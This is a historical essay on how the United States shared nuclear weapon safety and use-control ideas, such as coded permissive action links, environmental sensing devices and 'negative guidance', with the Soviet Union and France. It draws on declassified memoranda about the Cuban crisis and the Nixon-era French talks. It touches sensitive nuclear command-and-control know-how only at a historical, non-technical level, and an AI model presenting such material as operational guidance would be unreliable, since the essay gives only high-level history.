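# Sharing nuclear use-control and safety technology with France, Russia and Pakistan

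## What nuclear safety devices and coded locks do

States with nuclear weapons have to keep them from exploding by accident, being used without authorisation or falling into other hands. Since the first years of its arsenal, the United States has worked on equipment and procedures for this, including explosives that resist fire and impact, sensors that keep a warhead from arming until it is in flight, and coded locks called permissive action links (PALs). It has also helped other nuclear states protect their weapons. In the early 1960s American officials publicised the idea of the coded lock to the Soviet Union, and from the 1970s American experts held secret safety talks with France. After the Soviet collapse, the United States paid for protective equipment in Russia, and engineers from the two countries' weapons laboratories worked together. The United States gave Pakistan guard equipment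 after 2001, but not coded locks. Critics have objected that such help gives away secrets or makes nuclear forces easier to deploy. More recently, artificial intelligence researchers have looked to this history as a precedent for sharing safety techniques between rivals.

### Accident, misuse and theft

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Matters Handbook 2020* (2020) divides the subject into safety, use control and security. Safety measures protect against an accidental nuclear explosion, such as one caused by a fire, a fall or an electrical fault. Use control covers measures to stop anyone using a weapon without an order from the proper authority. Security protects weapons and material against theft, seizure and sabotage. Some writers say "security" when they mean use control, which can confuse readers because a weapon can be well guarded against theft and still have no lock.

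A nuclear warhead contains chemical explosive, which starts the nuclear reaction. In an accident, that explosive can detonate and scatter plutonium without causing a nuclear explosion. This happened at least twice in the 1960s (Elliott, 2005, *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control*). In January 1966 an American B-52 bomber collided with a tanker aircraft while refuelling over Palomares, Spain, and dropped four thermonuclear bombs. The chemical explosive in two of them detonated on the ground, and clean-up crews removed more than 1,400 tons of contaminated soil. Two years later another B-52 caught fire and crashed near Thule Air Base in Greenland, and the explosive in all four of its bombs detonated. No American accident has produced even a partial nuclear explosion, though when a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961, all but one of the safety mechanisms in one of its bombs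 failed.

American rules now limit the chance of a premature nuclear explosion before a weapon receives its enabling and arming signals. That chance must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million in each accident, such as an aircraft crash or a shipboard fire. If the chemical explosive starts to detonate at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT must also not exceed one in a million. The Department of Defense treats safety as separate from reliability, which is the probability that a weapon will work as its designers intended. To be safe, a weapon must fail harmlessly even if no one is there to intervene.

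Insensitive high explosive is the most direct safeguard against an accident like Palomares. It resists shock and heat so well that the chance of an accidental detonation is negligible. Because it is heavier and bulkier than conventional high explosive, designers have left it out of some warheads. Other features keep stray electricity, such as current from lightning, away from the parts that start a detonation. Some warheads also have a fire-resistant shell that holds molten plutonium while crews put out burning fuel.

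An environmental sensing device (ESD) helps with both safety and use control. It blocks arming until the weapon has undergone the conditions of delivery, such as a missile's acceleration. A warhead that falls off a lorry therefore stays unarmed, and a stolen warhead is much less useful to a thief who doesn't have its missile. The device offers no protection against a crew that launches the missile.

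To guard against deliberate unauthorised use, the Americans rely on codes and on other people. A permissive action link prevents arming until someone enters the right code. Not every weapon has one, and the crews of intercontinental missiles, missile submarines and strategic bombers depend on codes that higher command sends them once the president has authorised use. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) claims only that coded devices "delay" deliberate unauthorised acts while easing authorised ones.

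The two-person rule applies whenever staff have legitimate access to a weapon. At least two screened people who know the task must be present throughout, and each must be able to recognise a wrong or unauthorised act by the other. Screening covers medical history, professional record and general trustworthiness, and continues for as long as the person holds the post.

Fences, sensors and guards protect against theft. The Pentagon wants its forces to detect an intruder as far from the weapon as possible, slow him down, and defeat him before he reaches it. If they fail, their orders are to regain control of the weapon immediately, and a coded lock gives them more time to do so.

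These measures differ greatly in how much a foreign helper would have to reveal or find out in order to pass them on:

| Danger | Main measures | Knowledge that would have to cross the border |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental explosion | Insensitive explosive, electrical isolation, environmental sensing devices | Usually some of the warhead's design |
| Use without orders | Two-person rule, staff screening, separate storage, coded locks | Little for the procedures; a great deal for a lock inside the warhead |
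| Theft, seizure or sabotage | Fences, sensors, guards, secure transport | Perhaps the layout and routine of storage sites |

### Coded locks from Category A to Category F

The first PALs were meant to keep allies from using American nuclear weapons without permission. By 1960 the United States had stationed nuclear weapons with allied forces in Europe. American legislators touring the bases found an armed fighter on a German runway with a German pilot in the cockpit. The only visible sign of American control was an eighteen-year-old sentry with a carbine. According to Elliott, the locks were originally developed to keep control of weapons on foreign soil.

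The first coded locks were mechanical combination locks, some of which let commanders give each of two people half of the code. Category A, the first true permissive action link (PAL), followed in the early 1960s. It was an electromechanical switch for missile warheads that accepted a single four-digit code, which the crew entered through a portable device. Category B applied the same principle to bombs and let the aircrew enter the code from the cockpit. Category C had a six-digit code and limited the number of wrong tries.

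A Category D lock could recognise several six-digit codes, so headquarters could release one group of weapons and leave the rest locked, or send a code for an exercise that unlocked nothing. Category F has a twelve-digit code, which allows a trillion possibilities, compared with ten thousand for Category A. Too many wrong entries, or tampering with the lock, will disable the weapon until the factory rebuilds it. American forces adopted this technology slowly. In 1981, almost twenty years after the first PALs, mechanical combination locks still protected about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe.

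Later locks depend on the design of the whole weapon because they must respond to tampering. Engineers could add an early switch to a warhead's electrical system as a separate part. A lock that disables the warhead when someone interferes with it must sit deep inside, and its designers need to know which components to disable and what state the warhead will be in afterwards. They therefore have to develop the lock and the warhead together, or at least with full knowledge of both designs.

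A government that asks for a Category F lock is therefore asking for much more than a component. Either American engineers would have to study its warhead closely enough to fit the lock, or they would have to show its engineers how American locks and warheads work together. *No PALs For Paks* (Lewis 2007) quotes the reporters David Sanger and William Broad, who found that some American officials feared teaching Pakistan too much about American weapons, while the Pakistanis suspected that an American device might hide a "kill switch". The suspicion had some basis, because some American weapons carry a command disablement system, which lets the people in charge of a warhead put it out of action.

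### Always and never

Under what insiders call the "always/never rule", a nuclear weapon must always work when it is supposed to and never detonate when it is not. Giles David Arceneaux and Peter Feaver, writing in Narang and Sagan's *The Fragile Balance of Terror* (2022), call this a dilemma because most steps towards meeting one demand make the other harder to meet. A leader who fears that a first strike will kill him can give his officers advance authority to fire, which makes retaliation more likely but also lets more people start a nuclear war. If he keeps the decision and the codes to himself, a rogue officer can do little, but an enemy who destroys the capital or cuts its communications may prevent any retaliation. Every state must hand over control at some point, since soldiers have to deliver the weapons. Arceneaux and Feaver sort arsenals by whether this happens in peacetime, early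 in a crisis, or late in one.

Even a rich state with good locks may put reliable launch ahead of preventing unauthorised use. Elliott repeats the well-known story that the Strategic Air Command, which ran American bombers and land-based missiles, set the codes for its Minuteman missiles to all zeros so that the locks would not slow a launch. The Air Force has denied it.

A state without locks can get much of the same protection by keeping its warheads disassembled or de-mated (stored away from their missiles or aircraft). The United States did something similar with its early bombs, keeping the fissile core in a separate capsule for the bomber's crew to insert on the way to the target, and ended the practice only in 1957. Separate storage needs no electronics and protects against both accidents and rogue officers as long as the parts stay apart, but the weapons take longer to ready for use.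 Christopher Clary, in another chapter of Narang and Sagan's volume, observes that many nuclear states began with disassembled or de-mated weapons, and that many of them later decided readiness was worth more than the safety and control they gave up. Locks reduce this tradeoff, because a leader can give troops complete weapons and still withhold the ability to fire them.

A new nuclear state has several reasons to neglect the "never" requirement. The superpowers built their control systems with what Feaver once called "virtually unlimited resources", whereas a poorer state may have to choose between more weapons and better care of the ones it has. Its arsenal is small and often close to a hostile neighbour, so its leaders may fear losing all of it to a surprise attack. If its army is also weaker than the neighbour's, the state may plan to use nuclear weapons first, which works only if officers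 near the front can act quickly. The Nautilus Institute's *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* (NC3 is nuclear command, control and communications) says that some of these states "cannot afford to have their force fail impotent". Their controls may loosen as a crisis goes on, when a mistake would do the most harm.

Scholars have disagreed since the early 1990s about how much outsiders should worry that new nuclear powers will neglect control of their weapons. Optimists expected these states to manage their arsenals at least as well as the superpowers had, and pessimists replied that the superpowers' record was not reassuring. Newer nuclear states can study American and Soviet practice, which the first nuclear powers could not. Arceneaux and Feaver also expect leaders who fear unrest at home to keep tighter control of their weapons. The pressure to neglect control therefore varies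 among states, and money or advice from abroad could plausibly help some of them resist it.

### Why a rival would help, and what the law allows

Self-interest can be reason enough to help an enemy make its nuclear weapons safer, even for a government that would prefer the enemy had none. If a warhead explodes by accident at a rival's air base during a crisis, the rival's leaders may conclude that someone has attacked them, and may retaliate before anyone can establish the cause. A launch by a rogue officer is worse, because the target country cannot tell it from a launch that the government ordered. Leaders would have little time to decide in either case. Clary notes that missiles between India and Pakistan would arrive so quickly that radar or satellite warning might leave no time for a decision. A stolen weapon could go off in a country that had no quarrel with the state that lost it.

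American law makes such help difficult. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) explains that the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gives the department government-wide authority over a class of secrets called Restricted Data. This class covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons and on the production of their uranium and plutonium. The department's *Protecting the Nation's Nuclear Information* lists as examples the systems that make a warhead safe, arm it and fire it. Formerly Restricted Data, which is still secret despite its name, is information that the Energy and Defense departments have jointly moved out of the first class because it mainly concerns the military use of weapons. It includes stockpile numbers, storage sites and "safety and storage information". According to the Department of Energy's *Formerly Restricted Data*,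 both classes are subject to the same limits on transmission to other countries, and unlike many other government secrets, neither is declassified automatically with age. Much of what an American engineer might want to tell a foreign colleague about preventing accidents therefore falls into one of these classes. A public Pentagon handbook does, however, describe what a PAL does.

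## Telling the Soviet Union about coded locks, 1961–1963

The Pentagon's public description of what a PAL does had a precedent in the early 1960s, when the first locks were going into service. Between 1961 and 1963 American officials explained the idea in print and in a public speech, then tried to make sure that people on the Soviet side had noticed. They gave the Soviet Union no hardware or drawings. Officials could say that a weapon wouldn't arm without a code and leave out how the lock worked, so this kind of help raised far fewer legal difficulties than the others the United States later tried.

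### From a magazine article to private conversations

The *Saturday Evening Post*, a mass-market weekly, first disclosed the locks in a 1961 article written with Pentagon help. The United States had not yet committed itself to buying them in quantity. President Kennedy made that commitment on 6 June 1962 in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), which ordered locks for every nuclear weapon already with NATO commands or on its way to them. This was the fifth of the options that Jerome Wiesner, his science adviser, had set out eight days earlier. The Atomic Energy Commission, which built the weapons, needed extra money from Congress to carry out the order.

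Kennedy's order covered weapons held by American troops as well as those assigned to allies, which probably made the American example more persuasive in Moscow. If the locks had gone only on weapons for allied forces, a Soviet reader could have seen them as a way to keep West Germans from firing American bombs, with no relevance to the Soviet army. Putting them on American soldiers' weapons showed that Washington wanted protection against its own officers too. But the order didn't extend to weapons outside NATO commands, so a sceptical Soviet general could still have asked why the Americans were praising a device they had left off much of their arsenal.

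John McNaughton made the fullest public statement in December 1962, at an international arms control symposium in Ann Arbor, Michigan. He was the Defense Department's general counsel and had a part in its arms control work. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Arms Control and Disarmament* (1962) lists him as accompanying Paul Nitze, the assistant secretary for international security affairs, at a hearing that September. A foreign government could reasonably assume that a man in his position had cleared his remarks. The symposium was prominent enough for Senator Humphrey to address its last general session on 20 December (*Regional Arms Control Agreements and the Economics of Disarmament*, 1962). The *Journal of Conflict Resolution* printed McNaughton's speech the following year as "Arms Restraint in Military Decisions".

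A speech at a university in the American Midwest could easily have escaped attention in Moscow, or struck Soviet officials as propaganda. American diplomats therefore pointed their Soviet counterparts to it, which also let them know that the US government meant it to be read. The subject came up again in 1963 at a meeting in Chicago and at the Pugwash conference, one of a series where scientists from both blocs discussed nuclear dangers as private individuals. In person, scientists could answer questions about why anyone would want such a device.

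The method also spared the Soviet government any embarrassment. It did not have to admit that its weapons lacked locks, sign anything or let a foreigner near a warhead, when negotiations over a nuclear test ban kept running into Soviet objections to inspection. It could read the speech, say nothing and have its engineers develop locks. But the Americans had no way to find out whether it had done so. They had asked for nothing in return, and a government that secretly adopts a rival's idea has little reason to tell the rival.

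Thomas Schelling, the Harvard economist who helped found arms control theory, held that sharing the concept was enough. The case for this is strong for the locks of that period. The first PALs were little more than coded switches, which a country that had built hydrogen bombs and put a man into orbit could certainly make. But Soviet planners may not have considered that a government could let its troops hold a complete weapon and still withhold the ability to fire it. They also learned from the announcement that the American military, which cared as much as their own about being able to fire, had found the arrangement tolerable. Knowing that a rival has made something work and thinks it worth the money can save an engineering organisation a long internal argument.

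Schelling's point has limits, though. Soviet designers given only a general description would still have had to work out for themselves how to keep a lock from failing when a legitimate order arrived, and how to manage codes for hundreds of weapons spread over a continent. The concept also becomes a smaller part of what a recipient needs as locks grow more complicated and sit deeper inside the warhead.

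### The argument for keeping quiet

Officials in Washington disagreed about whether to tell the Soviet Union about coded locks. Opponents feared that if the Soviet Union had locks, it would put its missiles on full alert in a crisis.

The worry arose because storing warheads apart from their missiles delays a launch. That delay helped the United States, since fewer Soviet missiles would be ready to fire in the first hours of a confrontation, and perhaps some visible activity would give warning. With locks, a Soviet leader could order his troops to fit the warheads at the first sign of trouble, confident that no one could launch without his code. The locks would have made an unauthorised launch less likely but a large, deliberate one quicker to carry out. Nearly every later proposal to help another state control its weapons has raised the same worry.

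This was a good reason for silence if the Soviet leadership, without locks, would keep its warheads in storage through even the worst crisis, because storage already prevented unauthorised use and kept the missiles slow to launch. But if fear of attack would lead it to fit the warheads anyway, the United States would face missiles that were both ready and unlocked.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 shifted opinion towards telling the Soviet Union about the locks. It had shown that the Soviets were willing to send nuclear missiles thousands of miles from home and risk a war over them. McNaughton gave his speech about two months later.

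### How close Cuba came

Soviet records that came to light decades later strengthen the case American officials made at the time, and show that Moscow had its own reasons to want locks. *The "Lessons" of the Cuban Missile Crisis for Warsaw Pact Nuclear Operations* (Kramer, 1995) describes how much Soviet control of nuclear weapons in Cuba depended on one man's obedience.

General Issa Pliev commanded the Soviet forces in Cuba. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, and his defence minister, Rodion Malinovskii, chose him largely because he was an old friend of both. In the late summer of 1962 Malinovskii considered letting Pliev use short-range nuclear missiles against an American invasion if he lost contact with Moscow and had no other means of defence left. The staff prepared a written order on 8 September, but Malinovskii never signed it. On 22 and 25 October he cabled Pliev to forbid any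 use of nuclear weapons without Moscow's explicit authority.

On 26 October, when an invasion seemed imminent, Pliev cabled back that Fidel Castro wanted him to prepare for a nuclear strike, and that he had decided to move the warheads closer to the missiles but not yet issue them to the missile units. He asked Moscow to approve the move and to let him order the short-range missiles made ready for launch if American troops landed. Moscow immediately refused both requests.

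Pliev obeyed. According to Kramer, the weapons had no technical safeguards to stop him if he had not, though he would still have needed the cooperation of troops all along the chain of command. The only protection came from storing the warheads separately and from the discipline of the men guarding them. Pliev's request shows how this kind of protection weakens in a crisis, because he had a good military reason for wanting the warheads nearer their launchers.

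The cable partly supports both sides of the Washington argument. Without locks, Moscow kept the warheads in storage at the most dangerous moment of the Cold War, as those who favoured silence would have predicted. With locks, it might have felt able to let Pliev go ahead, and American troops would then have landed facing missiles ready to fire. But the warheads stayed in storage only because one general accepted an order that could have got him and his men killed. If American bombing had cut his communications first, he would have had to decide for himself.

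Two other episodes alarmed the Soviet leadership. Khrushchev had at first seriously considered giving Castro command of the Soviet forces in Cuba, including their short-range nuclear missiles and bombers. During the crisis Castro urged him to launch a nuclear strike on the United States if the Americans invaded, which Khrushchev had no intention of doing for Cuba's sake. On 27 October Soviet troops shot down an American U-2 reconnaissance aircraft, although their rules allowed them to fire only on attacking aircraft. Khrushchev and most of his colleagues wrongly believed that Castro had ordered it. Kramer concludes that one clear lesson of the crisis was the need for devices to prevent unauthorised or accidental launches, above all on weapons deployed abroad, where an enemy could more easily cut communications.

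### Whether the disclosure made the difference

Soviet weapons did later have locks. Stephen Meyer, an American political scientist who studied Soviet nuclear operations, presented evidence for this, as did an article by Vladimir Tolubko, who commanded the Soviet Union's land-based missile forces from 1972 to 1985. Meyer had to study a very secretive system from outside. Tolubko knew the weapons well, but as a serving commander writing about his own missiles, he had good reason to reassure readers. It is reasonable to accept that the locks existed, since an American outsider and a Soviet insider agree on this.

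Their evidence doesn't establish why the Soviet Union built the locks. If the first Soviet lock programme was already under way in 1961, Moscow had thought of the idea independently. If it began in 1963 or 1964, it could have been prompted by the Cuban crisis, by the hint in McNaughton's speech or, most plausibly, by both. Even a precise start date in those years wouldn't show which, because the crisis and the speech fell within about two months of each other. Soviet design records might settle the matter if they mention American publications, but Kramer notes that the most important papers on Soviet nuclear command were in Moscow archives that historians could barely use.

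The Soviet Union might well have built locks without American prompting. Its leaders worried about unauthorised use well before the Cuban missile crisis, and they strongly favoured central control, as their treatment of allies shows. From 1958 they supplied East European armies with aircraft and missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, but they kept every warhead in Soviet hands. In East Germany, special Soviet troops ran about sixteen storage sites, and the East German government had no say in where the sites were or how the Soviets looked after them. Agreements with Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland between 1965 and 1967 extended similar arrangements to those countries. A senior East European officer recalled that even Soviet officials could not enter the stores unless they were directly responsible for them.

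The same evidence can support the opposite conclusion. The United States had invented its locks largely because allied pilots sat in aircraft loaded with American bombs. The Soviet Union kept its bombs out of its allies' reach, and so lacked the most obvious reason to invent a lock. It relied on custody and trusted men, and in Cuba that approach had worked, though narrowly. After a crisis with no unauthorised launch, Soviet officials might well have decided that stricter orders and better guards were enough. Kramer says that the lessons of the crisis were only one factor in shaping the alliance's nuclear command, and not necessarily the most important, and that the crisis sped up an existing trend towards central control.

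The disclosure probably led the Soviet Union to adopt coded locks sooner, though it would probably have adopted them eventually anyway. Soviet leaders already wanted tighter control, and they learned of an inexpensive way to get it when they were most ready to listen. Even a modest gain in speed would have justified the effort of an article, a speech and some conversations. No one has produced the documents needed to establish that the Americans changed Soviet policy.

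### Caldwell's proposal to share locks more widely

By the 1980s the disclosure looked successful enough to build on. Dan Caldwell, an American political scientist, argued in the journal *Survival* in 1987 that the United States should share permissive action links with other nuclear states. The proposal was attractive because an unauthorised launch by any nuclear power could start a war that drew in others, and the United States had spent a quarter of a century improving a device that made such a launch less likely.

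The experience of 1961–1963 supports only part of this case. It indicates that the United States can give another nuclear state the idea of a lock without compromising American secrets, and that a capable recipient may then build its own. But other nuclear states did not need to hear the idea again in 1987, because McNaughton's speech had been in university libraries for more than twenty years. Any that still lacked locks either did not want them, perhaps because they feared a lock would fail when they needed to fire, or could not build good ones. A government that did not want locks would need persuading, while one that could not build good ones would need engineers who could discuss the inside of a warhead, and the American rules on Restricted Data would then fully apply.

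## Secret safety talks with France from 1971

In the early 1970s American officials began to discuss with France how well it protected its actual weapons, a subject they had left out of their public account of coded locks. France was an awkward ally. It had tested its first bomb in 1960 despite American opposition, and in 1966 President Charles de Gaulle had taken its forces out of NATO's integrated command. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* (1964) had committed the United States to opposing new national nuclear forces outside NATO's control, and officials read it as a ban on any help with French nuclear weapons. Richard Nixon, who became president in 1969, reversed this policy. His administration ran two secret programmes, one on nuclear safety and one on missiles, and had mixed success in keeping them apart.

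### How the talks opened

The French first asked the United States for help with missiles in December 1969, according to a National Security Archive summary reposted in Det danske Fredsakademi's *Kronologi over fredssagen og international politik 26. maj 2011* (2011). The summary covers declassified papers published in 2011 by William Burr of the Archive, a research institute in Washington. By late January 1970 the request had reached Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser. John Foster, who ran research and engineering at the Pentagon, offered to meet the French armaments minister, according to the Wilson Center's *French Nuclear History*, a collection of the same papers. On 24 February 1970 Nixon told President Georges Pompidou, who was visiting Washington, that their countries had the same goals and should find ways to cooperate, even if France meant to stay independent of NATO.

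Nixon also approved a dialogue on nuclear safety that year, as his defence secretary, Melvin Laird, recalled in early 1973 in *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Laird to President Nixon*. The formal orders came later, after Kissinger raised computers, missiles and safety together with Nixon in March 1971 and recommended only limited help with computers and missiles. Nixon issued his decisions on 29 March in two documents. The Wilson Center's *National Security Decision Memorandum 103, 'Military Cooperation with France'* (1971) loosened export limits on advanced computers and allowed some technical help with missiles, so long as it did not endanger American security or give France "a distinct new capability". *NSDM LIST 2*, an official register, lists the safety order as number 104.

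The safety programme started later than the other, although it sounded more innocent. The administration first had to brief Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Laird gave as the reason for the delay. Sonnenfeldt (1971), who handled European affairs on Kissinger's staff, reported on 8 April in *Memorandum from Helmut Sonnenfeldt to Henry A. Kissinger* that word of the computers and missile help had leaked to the committee, and that the State Department had not yet told the French what Nixon had decided. A week later Kissinger (1971), in *Memorandum from Henry A. Kissinger to Melvin R. Laird*, ordered the departments to tell the French "as soon as possible" and to work out what they would say if the press found out.

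In November, *Cable from William P. Rogers to American Embassy Paris* (Rogers, 1971) transmitted the terms in a letter from Foster to Jean Blancard, the senior French official for armaments. Foster listed the procedures and systems that the two sides could discuss and ruled out both Restricted Data, which covers weapon design, and Formerly Restricted Data, which includes some safety information. The joint committee heard the plan at about the same time. According to *Memorandum from Theodore L Eliot Jr. to Henry A. Kissinger* (Eliot, 1971), members asked which government had proposed the talks, what the Americans could reveal and how the talks would affect relations with Moscow. Most members approved, but Senator Stuart Symington did not.

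Under Foster's strict limits, American engineers could explain their rules for handling weapons, how they organised inspections and how they thought about risk, but not why a particular American warhead would survive a fire. By the following May, American officials seem to have relaxed the limits a little. Handyside (1972), in *Memorandum from Holsey G. Handyside, 'Status Report on Proposed Nuclear Safety Talks'*, told a British diplomat that the talks would include no Restricted Data that the French did not already have. If the Wilson Center's summaries of the two papers are exact, an American could now discuss a secret that French scientists had discovered for themselves, which Foster's wording had not allowed. The change matters because a French engineer who heard an American treat his finding as settled would learn that he was right.

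Handyside also repeated that Washington was keeping Britain informed without telling the French, and asked why London wanted so many updates. The French were hiding the talks from their own public, which believed that France's deterrent was wholly independent.

### What the safety talks achieved

Officials planned the first organisational meetings for 4 and 5 May 1972. By early 1973 the two sides had held two conferences, with people from the French defence and atomic energy establishments. Laird told Nixon that the exchange had been useful to both countries and that his department had kept within its instructions without much trouble.

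A year later the Americans had lost interest in the technical side. John Walsh, who worked on strategic weapons at the Pentagon, told the new defence secretary, James Schlesinger, in *Memorandum From the Deputy Director of the Office of Strategic and Space* that the United States would learn very little more from the talks. He added that American officials were now convinced that French safety designs and practices were adequate, and had checked them as far as the rules allowed. The French thought their designs had benefited and wanted to go deeper. They also wanted to cover operational matters, such as training the men who handled weapons and keeping the two countries' missile submarines out of each other's way. In April 1974 Donald Cotter likewise reported, in *From Donald R. Cotter, Assistant to the Secretary for Atomic Energy*, that the French mainly wanted further help with operations.

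The main result for the United States was therefore reassurance about another country's warheads, which it could get only if the French described them. Walsh's judgement deserves some weight because he was writing a top-secret paper for his own minister and had no reason to flatter France. But he was also discussing whether to suspend the talks, which is easier to propose if French weapons are already safe. The evidence that French designs improved is weaker, because it consists of what American officials said the French had told them. No one has identified a French warhead that became safer because of a particular conversation.

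The missile programme also included some safety work. In August 1973 Foster reviewed the missile problems the Americans had helped with, including unreliable gyroscopes, corroding gas tanks and the danger that a missile might launch by accident inside its submarine. He believed they had solved the last of these. Laird's list for the same programme includes procedures for safe ignition. The programmes were therefore split between warhead and missile, and the missile programme covered both accident prevention and better performance.

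### How negative guidance worked

In the summer of 1973 the French wanted help with their warheads, the kind of help US law made hardest to give. On 31 August Kissinger explained a way round this to Robert Galley, the French armed forces minister, on the patio of Kissinger's office at Nixon's residence in California. According to the State Department Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, they began by agreeing to say, if the press noticed, that Galley's plane had landed nearby on its way from Tahiti and he had called on an old acquaintance.

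Kissinger said that in some cases the Americans might not be able to supply information, but they could criticise what the French were doing. He suggested something like a seminar, in which French experts would describe three possibilities and the Americans would tell them which was wrong or too complicated. Officials came to use the term "negative guidance" for telling another country's engineers which of their approaches were mistaken without giving them a design. Kissinger openly explained that the administration had to be in a position it could defend at home. Galley asked whether advice on choosing between two triggers would need approval from Congress, and Foster thought not.

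French laboratories first had to produce several designs that might succeed and, where possible, test them. A very small group would then describe these designs to Foster's experts. Galley wanted no more than two or three French officials in contact with the Americans, and only two on warheads. The Americans, who had years of testing experience, would say which designs to drop, and the French officials would go home and direct the laboratories accordingly.

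To keep the secret, French officials also had to hide the source of the American advice from their own engineers. Blancard routed the exchanges through Brunay, who could choose one option when technicians reported three ways of doing something. Galley intended to present the advice as conclusions from that year's French tests, and also suggested telling staff that France had a good intelligence service. Sonnenfeldt joked that the Americans would have to catch a few French spies and put them on trial. The French expected the cover story to work better for warheads than for missiles, where more people would wonder where an idea had come from.

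The Americans gave away very little in each answer. If one of three designs is best, a French team needs at most two yes-or-no answers to find it, but without help it may need a series of nuclear tests in the Pacific. The answers are valuable because France has already done most of the work and lacks only the last, expensive piece of knowledge. Galley made this point to Schlesinger in September, saying that France would not ask how to design a warhead if it had never designed one, but that it did want help choosing among three approaches to the primary, the first stage of a thermonuclear weapon.

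Negative guidance carries less risk of spreading nuclear weapons to new states than handing over a design, because a country with no working laboratory has no candidate designs for anyone to criticise. But it is a poor way to keep secrets from a competent recipient. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one possibility from about a million, so a capable team that asked well-chosen questions for long enough could learn most of what it would have learned from a design.

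The method also required the French to reveal far more than the Americans did. Galley offered to show the Americans all of France's atomic data, which he called a sign of trust in Foster. Such disclosure was possible among allies. The Americans also had a practical reason to prefer this method. Foster explained that about 100,000 people in the United States worked on matters the French might ask about, and that it did harm to answer a man's problem with one system "by telling him the whole world of technology". Criticizing a real design keeps the discussion on what the recipient needs.

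It is much less certain how often the Americans used the method on warheads. Negative guidance was one of six areas of proposed cooperation when Schlesinger met Galley on 24 September 1973. Schlesinger thought the Americans could probably give it without breaking the law, but called it delicate. Brent Scowcroft, Kissinger's deputy, thought negative guidance was what the French needed most urgently and would save them the most time and money. In *Memorandum From the President’s Deputy Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)* (1973), he warned Kissinger that the Pentagon was reluctant to proceed without a formal presidential decision. Kissinger replied that he would speak to Schlesinger himself. Six months later, Walsh reported that no one had acted on any of the six areas.

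Giscard d'Estaing, who succeeded Pompidou in 1974, described negative guidance in his 1991 memoirs. In *US-French Nuclear Cooperation*, published by WMD Junction, the French strategic analyst Bruno Tertrais takes the American papers as confirming that Washington used it. The papers leave no doubt that both governments wanted it and that Kissinger had thought through how to conceal it, but they do not establish that an American expert told the French before 1975 which warhead design to choose. Warhead design was also a different subject from the safety talks. The method suits safety work well, though, because an engineer can say that a design would fail in a fire without explaining how his own survives. American and Russian laboratories used something similar in the 1990s.

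### Kissinger's use of the aid

Nixon offered Pompidou help with the French nuclear programme on 1 June 1973 and said that it carried no "political price" (the quotation comes from the Office of the Historian's *France, 1973–1976*, a guide to the papers). But that month one of his staff, Richard T. Kennedy, sent a colleague a review of the programme which suggested that the help could be a bargaining tool, particularly for improving France's relations with the rest of Europe (Kennedy 1973, *Memorandum from Richard T. Kennedy to William G. Hyland*).

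Kissinger was quarrelling with the European allies as a group and wanted to separate France from them. Another *Memorandum of Conversation* from the Office of the Historian records him telling Schlesinger and Foster in August that the French should get what looked like a step forward while receiving nothing yet. He called the plan "a totally cynical exercise". The Wilson Center's *Memorandum of Conversation, 'French Nuclear Discussion'* (1973) records Kissinger speaking on 9 August of making Galley "drool". Foster warned him that, however careful he was, the French later turned his words into an implied commitment.

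Kissinger also had strategic reasons to help. He thought that if France was going to have a deterrent, it ought to be a good one, and he feared that a failed programme would bring a neutralist government to power. But he wanted to control when France received the help. The aid gave him leverage because the French valued it and could not be sure of getting more.

In 1974 he and the Pentagon tested the leverage. France had refused to follow the American line at the Washington Energy Conference, a February meeting of oil-importing countries. Walsh warned Schlesinger that if the help continued unchanged, the French might conclude that being difficult had no consequences. He said Schlesinger could either suspend everything, including safety, or hold back new projects and warn the French that the existing programmes were at risk. Walsh preferred the warning, arguing that French technical staff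 knew how much they had to lose and would press their political leaders to be more cooperative.

Major General John Wickham, who worked in Schlesinger's office, wanted to suspend everything. He wrote on the memorandum that French political leaders did not regard the programme of safety and warhead handling as "particularly valuable", and attributed this view to Walsh's paper. But Walsh had doubted only that French politicians appreciated the missile help. On safety, he reported that the French thought their designs had benefited and wanted more. Although Wickham's note is weak evidence of French opinion, it is good evidence that an influential American officer considered the safety talks dispensable.

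Schlesinger did not mark his choice on the paper, but by 13 March his department had a plan to hold off new projects and freeze or slow existing work in both programmes. It was punishing France for a disagreement about oil partly by slowing talks meant to prevent nuclear accidents. A donor that helps make a rival's weapons safe in order to protect itself should not do this, because it would share the consequences of an accident. The Pentagon could make the threat at less risk than in 1972 because it had already satisfied itself that French weapons were safe enough.

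There is little sign that the pressure changed French policy. France did make one large concession in 1974, offering $100 million to settle the American claim for the cost of moving US forces out of France in 1966. In early 1973 Laird had urged Nixon to make any increase in missile help depend on progress on this claim, without telling the French explicitly. Ford accepted the offer in December 1974 and agreed to expand the nuclear help when he met Giscard in Martinique that month. The timing fits Laird's plan, but Giscard, a new president who wanted better relations with Washington, might have settled the claim anyway.

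Kissinger kept using this method after relations improved. In February 1975 he told Schlesinger that they had to "dribble this out" to look forthcoming while keeping control. Schlesinger agreed to spread the cooperation over at least a year. By August Giscard was complaining to Ford that the missile talks were going very slowly, and Kissinger agreed there had been "footdragging".

### Underground tests and the missile samples

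After Martinique the French asked for help with warhead design, with carrying several warheads on one missile and with underground testing. They also asked to test their own nuclear devices at the American site in Nevada. In *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, Kissinger advised Ford to refuse anything that required Congress's approval, which ruled out warhead design and the testing of French warheads. In June 1975 Ford approved a separate paper for each programme. He signed the missile memorandum himself and authorised Kissinger to sign the safety order. Kissinger preferred a personal memorandum from the president for the missile help because it was so sensitive.

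| | Nuclear safety | Missiles |
|---|---|---|
| Order of March 1971 | Memorandum 104 | Memorandum 103 |
| Contacts in 1974 | Cotter and a M. Baron | Barse, a Pentagon official, and a M. Brunet |
| Added in June 1975 | Underground testing | The next generation of French missiles |
| Ruled out in June 1975 | Restricted Data; tests of French nuclear devices | Restricted Data; warheads that separate towards different targets; exposure of French missile parts in Nevada |
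| Instruction to inform Congress | Yes | None |

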